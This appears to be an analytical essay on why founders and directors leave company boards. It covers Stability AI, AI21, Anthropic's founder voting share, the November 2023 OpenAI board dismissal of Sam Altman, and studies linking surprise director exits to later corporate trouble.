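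In Wasserman's study of 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s, half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old, and fewer than a quarter led their companies to a public share offering. Four in five of those who stepped down were forced to. In a later study of 6,130 start-ups, *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, he found that companies whose founders still controlled the board were worth roughly a fifth less than those whose founders had given up that control, and the same was true of companies whose founders were still chief executive. This correlation doesn't show that keeping control lowers a company's value, since investors may demand more control of the companies they value most.

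An earlier study by Wasserman, from 2003, complicates Hermalin and Weisbach's claim that success strengthens a chief executive against the board. He found that founders were more likely to lose the top job after finishing the first product or raising a large round of funding. Once the product exists, the company needs someone who can sell it, and a new round gives investors the votes to bring that person in. Both can be true if success strengthens a chief executive only while he seems hard to replace. A founder's exit soon after a big investment therefore isn't a sign of trouble in itself, and a shift in control is a plausible explanation for it.

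#### Emad Mostaque and Stability AI

Emad Mostaque founded Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. In March 2024 the company announced that he had resigned as chief executive and left the board to work on decentralised AI, which no single company owns. He wrote at the time that nobody could beat centralised AI with more centralised AI.

A shift in control is a plausible first explanation for Mostaque's departure from Stability. The company had raised about $100 million in 2022 from investors including the funds Coatue and Lightspeed. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that Coatue had written to the company asking for Mostaque's resignation. He left five months after the letter.

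Mostaque said when he left, however, that he still held more of the controlling shares than anyone else. If so, the investors could not have voted him out, and on paper he lost no power by resigning. But they could still refuse to fund him, and Stability was short of money and struggling to pay for computing. Several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion had also just left. Control changed hands that June, when a group of new investors put in about $80 million and installed a new chief executive and a new chairman.

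The company's failure explains the director's exit better than a contest for control does. The company was running out of money, so his votes mattered little, and control changed hands only after he left, as a condition of a rescue. His stated reason may still have been sincere, since he went on to start another venture on the same theme. That reason explains what he left to do, but not why he left that month.

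#### Amnon Shashua and AI21

Amnon Shashua founded the Israeli language-model company AI21 Labs in 2017 with Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen. In July 2026 he told the company that he intended to leave it and its board, according to a Hebrew-language article, *After layoffs of more than 60% of the employees: Amnon Shashua leaves AI21* (Orbach, 2026). The article gives no reason for his decision.

AI21 had raised about $636 million. Its last large round raised $300 million from investors including Google, Intel and Nvidia, and valued the company at $1.4 billion. In May 2026 it cut its staff from 180 to 70, turned to a new line of business, and signed an agreement worth tens of millions of dollars with the computing company Nebius. Shashua announced his departure about two months later.

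He also had plenty of other work. He spends most of his time on Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems; Mentee Robotics, which Mobileye bought for about $900 million; and doubleAI, an AI company he started in late 2023. Investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into doubleAI at a valuation of more than $1 billion.

His other ventures alone can't explain the timing. He was already running Mobileye when he helped found AI21, and he stayed on AI21's board for more than two years after starting doubleAI. The recent change was the layoffs. In the decision rule, AI21's decline lowered the value of anything he could achieve there (B), while doubleAI's growth raised the gain from leaving (E). Together these probably explain his exit, and I put more weight on AI21's decline because it came so soon before he left.

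The case for a shift in control is much weaker. Orbach reported no dispute among the founders and no investor who gained Shashua's seat. If a new investor took over the board within a few months, this explanation would be worth reconsidering, but the most likely one would still be a rescue like Stability's.

### What happens when an Anthropic founder leaves

Anthropic's founders have largely avoided Wasserman's choice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2 per cent of the company before its share offering, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. That was one of the smallest stakes for a founder in his position. After the offering, each of the seven co-founders holds about 3.2 per cent of the Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, according to prospectus figures reported by Financial Express. If votes came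 only from these shares, at one vote each, the seven would together have about 22 per cent. But the Class F share they own jointly carries 50.1 per cent of all votes, which brings their total to roughly 61 per cent.

The founder share was added late in the process. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the seven drafts of the prospectus and found no founder share in the first, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust held control. A later draft added the share, with no expiry date. Multiple share classes are becoming more common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cited figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades.

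Ritter also found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, whereas those with a single class trailed by 2.4. That seems to contradict Wasserman, who found that founder control was associated with lower company values. But the founders who can insist on extra votes when they sell shares to the public are mostly those whose companies investors are very eager to own, so neither result proves that founder control makes a company better or worse.

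The rules took effect with the offering, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* dated the first day of trading to 19 November 2026. Inside Founder LLC, a majority decides how to vote the Class F share. Founders can give away almost all of their ordinary shares and keep their votes in the LLC, which matters because all seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. They lose those votes when they leave, and so give up some control that they could not have lost by selling shares.

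Each departure also gives the remaining founders more weight. The table shows how many votes are needed to direct the Class F share as the group shrinks, assuming a majority means a majority of current members. The last column shows how many more votes Dario and Daniela Amodei would need if both stayed and voted together, though there is no sign that they act as a bloc.

| Founders remaining | Votes needed | Allies the Amodeis would need |
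|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | None |
| 2 or fewer | The share lapses after 90 days | – |

With three founders remaining, two of them could direct just over half of the votes at one of the world's most valuable companies. An even number of founders can deadlock. Lichtenberg explained that the Class F share then votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares.

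A single departure can therefore decide who sits on the board. Suppose Yasmin Razavi, who holds one of the three seats that the trust doesn't fill, faces a rival candidate. The founders back her by four to three, but the other Class A holders oppose her so heavily that 60 per cent of Class A votes go against her. She keeps her seat because the whole Class F share goes to her. Now suppose one of her four supporters had left in the spring to teach at a university, having quarrelled with no one. The founders split three to three, the Class F share divides 60 to 40 like the Class A shares, and she loses her seat, though nobody pressed her to resign. This assumes that the departed founder still votes his ordinary shares as before.

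Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and, according to the prospectus, is often described as a co-founder. But Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted that he isn't a member of Founder LLC. His departure therefore wouldn't change the founders' vote.

The largest shift would come with the fifth departure. The Class F share ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining. Ordinary stockholders would then elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. The trust would keep its four seats because its own special share has no expiry date. The board would then switch to staggered terms, so if one of the three stockholder seats came up each year, stockholders would need three annual meetings to replace all three directors.

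The trust could still elect the majority of the board, but the founders would no longer be there to balance that power. Mowshowitz expected that the trust would in effect run Anthropic from then on. The fifth founder to leave might be retiring for health reasons and have no view on the shift in control.

None of this is close to happening. All seven founders have stayed since they left OpenAI to start the company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. If one does leave, an outsider can work out the effect on control from the rules and the number of founders who remain, without guessing the motive.

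### Reading control into an exit afterwards

The best argument against attributing a director's exit to a shift in control is that somebody always gains power when a director leaves. If one of five directors leaves and isn't replaced, each remaining director's share of the votes rises from a fifth to a quarter. Chief executives of growing companies also tend to become more powerful over the years, so almost any exit will come shortly before some increase in somebody's power. An outsider who looks for someone who gained from an exit will therefore find one, whether or not that gain explains why the director left.

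Jay Kreps's departure from Anthropic's board did nothing to help the founders obtain the Class F share, which was to give them 50.1 per cent of the vote. Kreps held one of the trust's seats, and the share has no vote on those, so it would give the founders no say over his successor. The timing could easily lead readers to think the founders were clearing the board of independent directors, because he left in May 2026 and the press learned of the founders' planned voting power that September.

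This explanation means little unless some possible evidence would count against it. It is much weaker if the people who chose the departing director also choose an equally independent successor, if the person who supposedly gained control tried to persuade her to stay, or if she had accepted her new job before any dispute began. It also fits poorly if the director had enough votes to stop the shift, as Mostaque claimed to have, unless the company was about to run out of money.

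Writing down a prediction when a director resigns is a good precaution. On the day Holm resigns from Tallis, an outsider who suspects a shift in control could predict that within a year the chief executive will have an ally in Holm's seat, or the board will have approved something she had blocked. If neither has happened by then, the outsider should mostly give up that explanation.

I say "mostly" because these checks would have failed in Musk's case. In early 2018 the rules for choosing OpenAI's board had not changed, no one had put an ally in his seat, he had promised to keep giving money, and his conflict of interest was real. A careful outsider would have concluded that control had little to do with his leaving. When a company is private and both sides have agreed on a polite explanation, finding no sign of a struggle is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

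## The OpenAI board exits of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. He was back within five days, and three of the four soon left the board. Outsiders can compare what the people involved said when they had to be discreet with what they said later. Some of the later statements are sworn testimony from the lawsuit that also made public the emails behind Musk's departure.

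### The five days

Three earlier departures had left the board with six members. Altman ran the company with Greg Brockman, its president and board chair, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The independent directors needed Sutskever's vote to reach the necessary four.

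At noon on Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Every other director except Brockman was on the call, according to the account Brockman posted that evening. Minutes later, Sutskever told Brockman that he was losing his board seat but could keep his job. OpenAI (2023) then announced that the board had concluded, after a review, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The notice described Brockman only as stepping down as chairman, but left him off its list of remaining directors. He quit within hours, Fortune (2023) reported. Three senior researchers, including the head of a team that evaluated potential AI risks, also left that day, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

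On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had acted over a breakdown in communication with Altman, not over malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Meanwhile the directors, looking for other ways to keep OpenAI going, met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. According to Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, Sutskever later confirmed this in court and said he had not been excited by the idea.

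Altman's allies pressed for his return all weekend. He has said he was ready to accept his dismissal until others fought back. But Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The Newyorker, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, that Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house and spent more than twelve hours a day on calls. Talks failed on Sunday. The board then replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

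Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board and had learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. On Monday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman unless every director resigned and both men came back. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them.

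Employees also had financial reasons to sign the letter. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. The letter is therefore good evidence that staff wanted the company to survive, but weaker evidence of what they thought about Altman's honesty.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became its chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined, and D'Angelo kept his seat.

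### How each director left

Journalists and witnesses have described Toner's and McCauley's departures differently. The Mendocino Voice (2026) wrote that McCauley resigned, while The Verge's *OpenAI is low on Toner* (2023) described Toner as ousting herself. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier that year, testified that she was concerned about directors being "expelled".

| Person | Part in the dismissal | What happened to the seat | Kind of exit |
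|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Its target | Four directors removed him; he rejoined the board in March 2024 | Removal |
| Greg Brockman | Not invited to the call | The same four removed him; he returned as president without a seat | Removal |
| Ilya Sutskever | Voted for it, then backed Altman's return | Gave up his seat under the settlement; stayed at the company until May 2024 | Negotiated exit |
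| Helen Toner | Voted for it | Formally resigned on 29 November | Negotiated exit, under pressure |
| Tasha McCauley | Voted for it | Resigned under the same settlement | Negotiated exit, under pressure |
| Adam D'Angelo | Voted for it | Kept his seat | None |

The board chose its own members, so nobody had the legal power to remove Toner or McCauley against the wishes of a majority of it. Even after Sutskever changed his mind, the three independent directors outnumbered him and could have held out for as long as they stayed united.

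The directors still faced a lot of pressure. Toner told The Wall Street Journal that December that a company lawyer had claimed they were legally required to resign at once, because they would breach their fiduciary duties if OpenAI fell apart. She disagreed, since directors of the nonprofit owed their first duty to its mission. She had reportedly told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with that mission.

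Her decision to settle is consistent with that belief, because Microsoft's offer meant that holding out would probably not have stopped OpenAI's work. Most of the same people would have continued it at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could oversee them. In the decision rule, the chance that staying would change anything (p) had fallen close to zero, while a negotiated exit still gave the directors some influence over who replaced them.

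The settlement differed from the staff's demands in ways that suggest bargaining. The staff had asked for every director to leave, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an independent investigation of the events. Taylor and Summers later wrote that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. D'Angelo gave the new board a member who knew the old board's complaints first-hand, which is probably why the outgoing directors wanted him to stay.

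Sutskever's position was different because he was also an employee and a co-founder. When the new board took over on 29 November, Altman wrote to staff that he bore Sutskever no ill will and hoped they would keep working together, though Sutskever would no longer be a director. A reader who looked only at the new board would not know that Sutskever lost his seat even though he had voted to reinstate Altman. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

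### What the participants said over three years

#### From the notice to the review

In its notice of 17 November, the board gave a reason for removing Altman but no examples. Over the next few days, other people ruled out some explanations but did not offer one. Lightcap said the cause was not a failure in the company's safety practices, and Shear wrote on 20 November that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

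The same day, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and had never meant to harm OpenAI. He did not withdraw the complaint about Altman's candour, though many people read his statement as a retraction. He has since testified that he changed sides to stop the company from collapsing. His regret gives an outsider evidence about the consequences of the dismissal, but little about whether the grounds for it were true.

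Toner first explained the decision publicly when she resigned on 29 November. She wrote that it had concerned the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not been trying to slow down OpenAI's work. In December she told The Wall Street Journal that the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI and help it achieve its mission. The Verge pointed out that she still could not give a specific reason. However, the host of a podcast on which she later appeared said that she "was advised to keep mum" during the investigation, according to the transcript on Podchaser.

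The law firm WilmerHale carried out that investigation for Taylor and Summers. It interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust between the board and Altman. They did not find that it arose from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers.

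The lawyers also criticised the board for dismissing Altman quickly, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or giving him a chance to answer. They found that the board had expected the dismissal to ease problems among the company's managers and had not foreseen the upheaval that followed. They concluded that the board had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct had not required it to.

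OpenAI presented the review as a vindication of Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board the same day. He also apologised, saying he should have acted with more grace and care when he believed a former director was harming OpenAI. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. OpenAI has published only the summary, so outsiders cannot see how the lawyers dealt with each allegation. Zilis testified in 2026 that this troubled her more than anything else about the affair, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's trial coverage for The Verge.

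#### The first examples, in May 2024

In May 2024, Toner and McCauley went further in an Economist article arguing that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. They wrote that senior OpenAI leaders had complained privately to the board, accusing Altman of cultivating "a toxic culture of lying" and of behaviour that could be described as psychological abuse. The Washington Post had reported such complaints in December 2023, and two of the directors who had heard them were now confirming the report under their own names.

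Days later Toner gave examples on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the outside directors had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, a remark Hetzner (2024) put in the headline of *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said Altman had presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI without telling them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. According to Toner, he had also given them wrong information several times about the company's few formal safety processes. She said he had lied to other directors to try to get her off the board after she co-wrote a research paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's caution.

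*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a forum post, examines her claims one at a time, which is useful because they differ in seriousness. Withholding information, misrepresenting events and lying outright are separate accusations, and an example of withheld information doesn't establish that someone lied.

Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that they did not accept the former directors' account. In six months of almost daily contact, they had found Altman forthcoming and collegial. They also wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That might explain why nobody thought the board needed to know, but it doesn't contradict Toner. Altman said he significantly disagreed with her recollection.

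#### Under oath

Sutskever's deposition (testimony under oath before a trial) on 1 October 2025 changed the understanding of events more than any other account, because it showed how the case against Altman was assembled. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Most of its screenshots came from Murati. He sent it in a form that would disappear because he feared what Altman would do if he learned of it. Farrow and Marantz described about seventy pages of material, perhaps because Sutskever also wrote a memo about Brockman.

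He also said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He conceded that the process had been rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience.

Several more witnesses testified at the trial in April and May 2026. McCauley, who had said much less in public than Toner, testified by video that the directors had "buckets of concerns" (The Mendocino Voice). These covered resistance to oversight, lies, and repeated crises that she attributed to Altman's behaviour. She also said that others in the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reported the same testimony, and its title includes a phrase that Toner and McCauley had used in The Economist.

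Toner gave her reasons more fully than before. In a Business Insider extract quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she cited problems with Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes and concerns raised by two of his managers. Zilis supported her on ChatGPT, testifying that the whole board had been extremely concerned about the lack of communication about it.

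Murati's testimony criticized both Altman and the board. She said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). He had also told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked her whether this was true, she answered no, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026). But she had still wanted Altman to remain chief executive, and she said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

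Sutskever's testimony does not fit easily with Murati's. He said that they had long discussed Altman's behaviour and had talked about removing him. She supplied much of the material for his memo, then pressed the directors to justify using it. Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thought the exhibits mostly made Murati's story more confusing. She may have wanted the board to restrain Altman without dismissing him, or she may have changed her mind when the company began to fall apart.

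Asked in court on 12 May whether he was trustworthy, Altman said he believed so, according to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He acknowledged that he had at times in his life not told the truth, and that he had heard business associates call him a liar. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide who was right about 2023.

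In November 2026 Toner told The Verge's podcast *Decoder* that she would "of course" vote the same way again and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She made no new allegation about Altman, but argued that people would be in a bad position if their hopes for the future depended on one person being trustworthy. She called for different structures and for more people to have a say.

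Helen Toner's accounts have become more detailed since her resignation, but her central explanation has barely changed. She had already told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that the directors weren't getting the information they needed and could not do their job without trusting the chief executive.

### The main claims and the evidence

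| Claim | Who made it | The answer from Altman or OpenAI | Documents or sworn testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board did not hear about ChatGPT before its release | Toner, Zilis | Taylor and Summers called it a research project on an existing model; they did not say that the board knew | Both women testified to it |
| Altman concealed his ownership of the Startup Fund | Toner | OpenAI said that the arrangement was temporary and gave him no financial interest | Company filings confirm the ownership, but not what he told directors |
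| He misinformed directors about safety processes | Toner | He disputed her recollection in general terms | Murati's testimony describes a similar false statement, made to her rather than the board |
| He misled directors to get Toner off the board | Toner | Someone familiar with his view told The New Yorker that he had been clumsy but had not manipulated anyone; he later apologised for his handling of a director | Toner testified that he manipulated board processes |
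| He set executives against each other | Sutskever, Murati | Taylor and Summers found him collegial with his managers | Both testified to it, and Sutskever's memo collected screenshots |
| The board dismissed him without a fair process | WilmerHale, Murati | This is part of OpenAI's own case; Toner answered that he would have undermined the board if warned | Murati testified to it, and Sutskever conceded that the process was rushed |

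The claim about ChatGPT is among the best supported, but "the board" here means only the directors outside the company. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors in November 2022 and must have known about the release. Two reports of how Toner found out vary slightly but could easily both be true. The Verge's reporters heard her say that she saw screenshots on Twitter, while Business Insider reported that she first learned of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew.

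Sutskever's and Murati's accounts corroborate each other less than two witnesses' accounts normally would, because much of his memo came from her. Toner and McCauley also relied on that memo, but they had dealt with Altman directly for years, so their complaints about what he told the board are stronger evidence than their complaints about how he treated his managers.

Most of the witnesses also had something to gain or lose. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Murati and Sutskever run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever also told the court that he owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, which gave him a strong reason not to damage it.

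### Trust, safety or control

Both sides accept that trust between Altman and the board broke down, but they disagree about whether he had given the directors good reason to distrust him. WilmerHale's reference to a breakdown in the relationship doesn't settle that question.

The current leadership has a respectable case that the directors overreacted. The directors relied on a dossier compiled by a colleague who had wanted Altman gone for a year. Its material came largely from one other executive, and they never asked Altman to respond to it. They did not foresee that most of the staff would threaten to leave. Murati, whose complaints had helped lead to the dismissal, wanted Altman to stay. An experienced board might have hired lawyers to investigate first, set conditions for Altman, and dismissed him only if he broke them. Taylor and Summers, who had not been involved in the dispute, then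 worked with him for months and did not find the problem the directors had alleged.

Their good experience isn't very strong evidence about the earlier period, though. A chief executive who has just lost his job over his candour has a strong reason to be open with the directors who take over. Murati testified that her problems with him continued after he came back. The directors who dismissed him also had an answer to the complaint about process. They could hardly investigate him for hiding information while relying on his help, and they thought he would use any warning against them. The campaign that brought him back makes this fear look reasonable, but the fear doesn't excuse dismissing him without a better explanation ready for the staff.

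Safety mattered more than OpenAI's summary suggests, but probably not because of a disagreement over a particular product. The strongest evidence comes from Sutskever. According to the opening of Farrow and Marantz's article, reposted by ephektikoi in *Link*, he told another director that Altman shouldn't "have his finger on the button". He told the court that Altman's conduct was not conducive to any grand goal, including creating safe artificial general intelligence. McCauley testified that the stakes for AI safety were about to rise while directors doubted they were overseeing the business properly.

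Two months before the dismissal, the Platformer journalist who wrote *OpenAI's alignment problem* asked Toner on stage whether she would use the board's power to halt OpenAI's attempt to build such a system. A board that may have to make that decision needs a chief executive who reports dangers accurately, so a false statement about a safety review would matter a great deal even if the model turned out to be harmless. OpenAI's review process was also immature at the time. Toner testified that the safety board's methods had become only "somewhat less slapdash".

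But Lightcap, Shear, Toner and WilmerHale all denied, in some form, that a dispute over safety caused the dismissal. Lightcap and WilmerHale's client had an interest in reassuring customers. Toner's denial is fairly persuasive because she could have won sympathy from many people worried about AI by claiming the opposite. It also matters that the head of a team evaluating AI risks left on the first day, apparently because the board had removed Altman. Concern about safety seems to explain why the directors thought a dishonest chief executive was intolerable, but it doesn't seem to have been a separate reason to dismiss him.

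There is also good evidence of a struggle for control. Altman had tried to remove Toner that autumn, and Sutskever had waited for a board with fewer of Altman's friends. If Altman had replaced one of the four, the board would no longer have had the votes to dismiss him. The directors therefore had a reason to move quickly, whether they wanted power for its own sake or only to keep the ability to supervise him. The merger talks with Anthropic began after the dismissal, when OpenAI was already in danger of losing its staff, though they could look like an attempt to hand the company to a rival.

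Some people suspected D'Angelo of acting in the interests of Poe, a Quora chatbot service that competed with some of OpenAI's products. After his return, Altman wrote that D'Angelo had always been open about this conflict and had offered to leave the board if necessary. Altman had little reason to defend a man who had just voted to fire him, which makes his statement more credible. None of the independent directors held shares in OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley ended up with less power than they started with. The known facts are more consistent with directors trying to keep the board's authority than with directors wanting to run the company.

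The directors' own exits had much more to do with control of the board than with distrust of Altman. Toner and McCauley distrusted him in October 2023 but stayed on the board, even after dismissing him. They left because Altman's return required new directors. By March 2024 the board had seven members, including Altman, and D'Angelo was the only one who had voted to remove him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked the same kind of safety experience.

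This shift was not visible in the written rules. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors both before and after the crisis, and neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote on the board. Even so, Zilis testified that she was alarmed to hear Nadella describe Microsoft as below, above and around OpenAI.

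## Leaving to keep a distance from risk

Toner and McCauley stayed on OpenAI's board despite distrusting Altman. Other directors who shared that distrust might have left early to distance themselves from what happened next. A director may do this for legal, reputational or moral reasons, or all three. But an exit that protects her reputation may not ease her conscience, and may make her legal position worse.

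### What a director may want to get away from

Suppose Ines Holm learns that the managers of Tallis AI want to release a product after skipping half of its safety tests. If she fears a lawsuit, she should leave before the board approves the release, because directors answer mainly for decisions made while they serve. She also needs proof that she objected, so she will probably ask the board to record her objection in the minutes. She will probably also hire her own lawyer. Outsiders won't see the record or the lawyer.

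Her reputation depends more on when the public finds out. Holm could vote for the release in March, leave in April to spend more time on her research, and look blameless when the product causes an accident in October.

Such an exit doesn't help a director who wants to avoid complicity, meaning a moral share in a wrong that other people commit. She has already voted for the release and, by leaving quietly, has warned no one about it. A director who leaves for moral reasons would want to go before the vote even if nobody ever learned why, and would often want to speak up. Outsiders are therefore more likely to hear about moral objections than about the other two motives, if directors feel free to voice them.

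### What tends to follow a surprise exit

In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the chairmen of Vodafone and Nokia resigned as outside directors of Ford. Ford explained that both had heavy responsibilities at their own companies and had recently begun advising government bodies. The resignations prompted press questions about Ford's stability. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010) open *The dark side of outside directors* with this episode and ask whether outside directors tend to quit when they expect bad news. Ford lost a great deal of money in 2008 but, unlike General Motors and Chrysler in 2009, did not go bankrupt.

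Ford alone can't settle the question, so the researchers looked at thousands of exits. In a much revised version of their paper, *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (2015), Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz studied 16,497 independent directors at 2,282 listed American companies between 1999 and 2010. They counted a director as gone when her name was missing from the company's next proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before the annual meeting. By this measure, 7,154 of 23,035 directorships ended.

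Many of these directors had reached retirement age. To set such cases aside, the researchers built a statistical model of how long directors stay. Being over 69 roughly tripled a director's rate of leaving, and a record of missed meetings more than doubled it. A recent appointment to another board raised the rate by about a fifth, and the chief executive's departure in the previous year raised it by about a quarter. The researchers called an exit a surprise if the model had given the director more than a 75 per cent chance of staying another year. Their most careful measure also accounted for the company's size, risk and past results, so that exits forced by a struggling company would usually count as expected. By that measure, about 30 per cent of the exits were surprises.

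Companies did worse after these exits. For a year, their shares returned roughly 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points less per month than those of companies that had lost no independent director, after adjustment for other known influences on returns. By the second year, their return on assets (profit relative to what a company owns) had fallen by about 0.7 percentage points more than at similar companies. Investors also reacted worse to these companies' acquisitions. The table gives the figures for bad events in the year after an exit.

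| Event within 12 months | Average rate for all companies | Increase after a surprise exit | Increase relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company corrects its accounts because of irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 points | 25.5% |
| Shareholders sue, alleging fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points | 23.8% |
| Share price has an extremely bad month | 13.8% | 1.3 points | 9.4% |
| Any of these, or a badly received acquisition | 18.8% | 3.1 points | 16.5% |

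Nothing similar followed expected exits. Share prices fell by 0.4 to 0.7 per cent around the announcement of a surprise exit, so investors seem to notice some of the difference. But the slow decline over the following year suggests that they didn't react enough.

#### Whether the exits caused the trouble

A company might get into trouble because it has lost a good director. Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested this using the deaths of 124 independent directors, because a death removes a director for reasons unrelated to what she knows about the company's future. If losing a director causes trouble, trouble should also follow deaths. The researchers found no clear fall in profits after deaths and no clear rise in bad events overall, so they concluded that directors more likely leave because they see trouble coming.

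The test's sample of 124 deaths is small for studying events as rare as fraud lawsuits, and for extremely bad months on the stock market, the results did suggest that losing a director may do harm. The test also can't distinguish a director who leaves to protect her reputation from one who leaves to avoid an expected year of emergency meetings.

The 2010 version had no such test. The researchers relied on timing instead. The conduct behind a fraud lawsuit usually lasts more than a year, and the lawsuit arrives some months later, so a director who has just left was probably on the board during that conduct. That version covered more companies, over an earlier period, and used a much looser definition of surprise, which about four in five exits met. It put the rise in corrected accounts at 19 per cent and the rise in lawsuits at 31 to 35 per cent. When Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017) published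 the work in *The Review of Financial Studies*, they kept the title and conclusions of the 2015 draft, from which the figures above come. The link between surprise exits and later trouble held in a new sample and under a stricter definition, which makes it more believable.

#### What the figures reveal about one director

The figures are much weaker evidence of why any particular director left. Roughly 22% of companies with a surprise exit had a bad event within a year, compared with about 19% of companies overall.

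Suppose some directors left because they foresaw trouble, and the rest left for private reasons and their companies then ran into trouble at the average rate. The first group could produce the whole increase by making up about 4 in 100 surprise exits if they were always right, or about 10 in 100 if they were right half the time. The real share could be larger, because the researchers counted only four kinds of trouble and stopped after a year. But unless directors are poor at predicting trouble, most surprise exits had some other cause.

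One possible cause is a disagreement about company policy, as Gocek (2017) noted in a digest of the article for investors. He also thought the researchers trusted their model a lot, since they used it to decide which exits were surprising and did not ask any directors.

The study is also harder to apply to AI companies. It measured financial trouble at listed companies, and directors can often see that kind of trouble coming in the accounts. The danger of a future model is much harder to foresee, and a director who fears it could be right for years without the company correcting any figures in its accounts.

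### Why resigning may not end a director's liability

A director who leaves because she fears a lawsuit may not be much safer afterwards. Eckstein and Granov, in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, recalled a 1989 case in which a judge compared directors who "jump ship" to an airline pilot who carelessly aims a full plane at a mountain and bails out before it hits. The pilot can't escape blame by pointing out that he wasn't at the controls when it crashed.

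According to Raymond's *Director resignation and fiduciary duties*, the general view was that directors could resign whenever they liked, as long as the company still had someone to lead it. In 2013, two rulings by the Court of Chancery in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, made this less certain.

The first concerned Puda Coal, whose entire business was in China. Shareholders alleged that its chairman had transferred most of its assets out of the company without paying for them. The independent directors, who were a majority of the board, did not notice for 18 months, until an outsider told them, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2013). They tried to pursue the matter, were obstructed and resigned, leaving the chairman as the only director.

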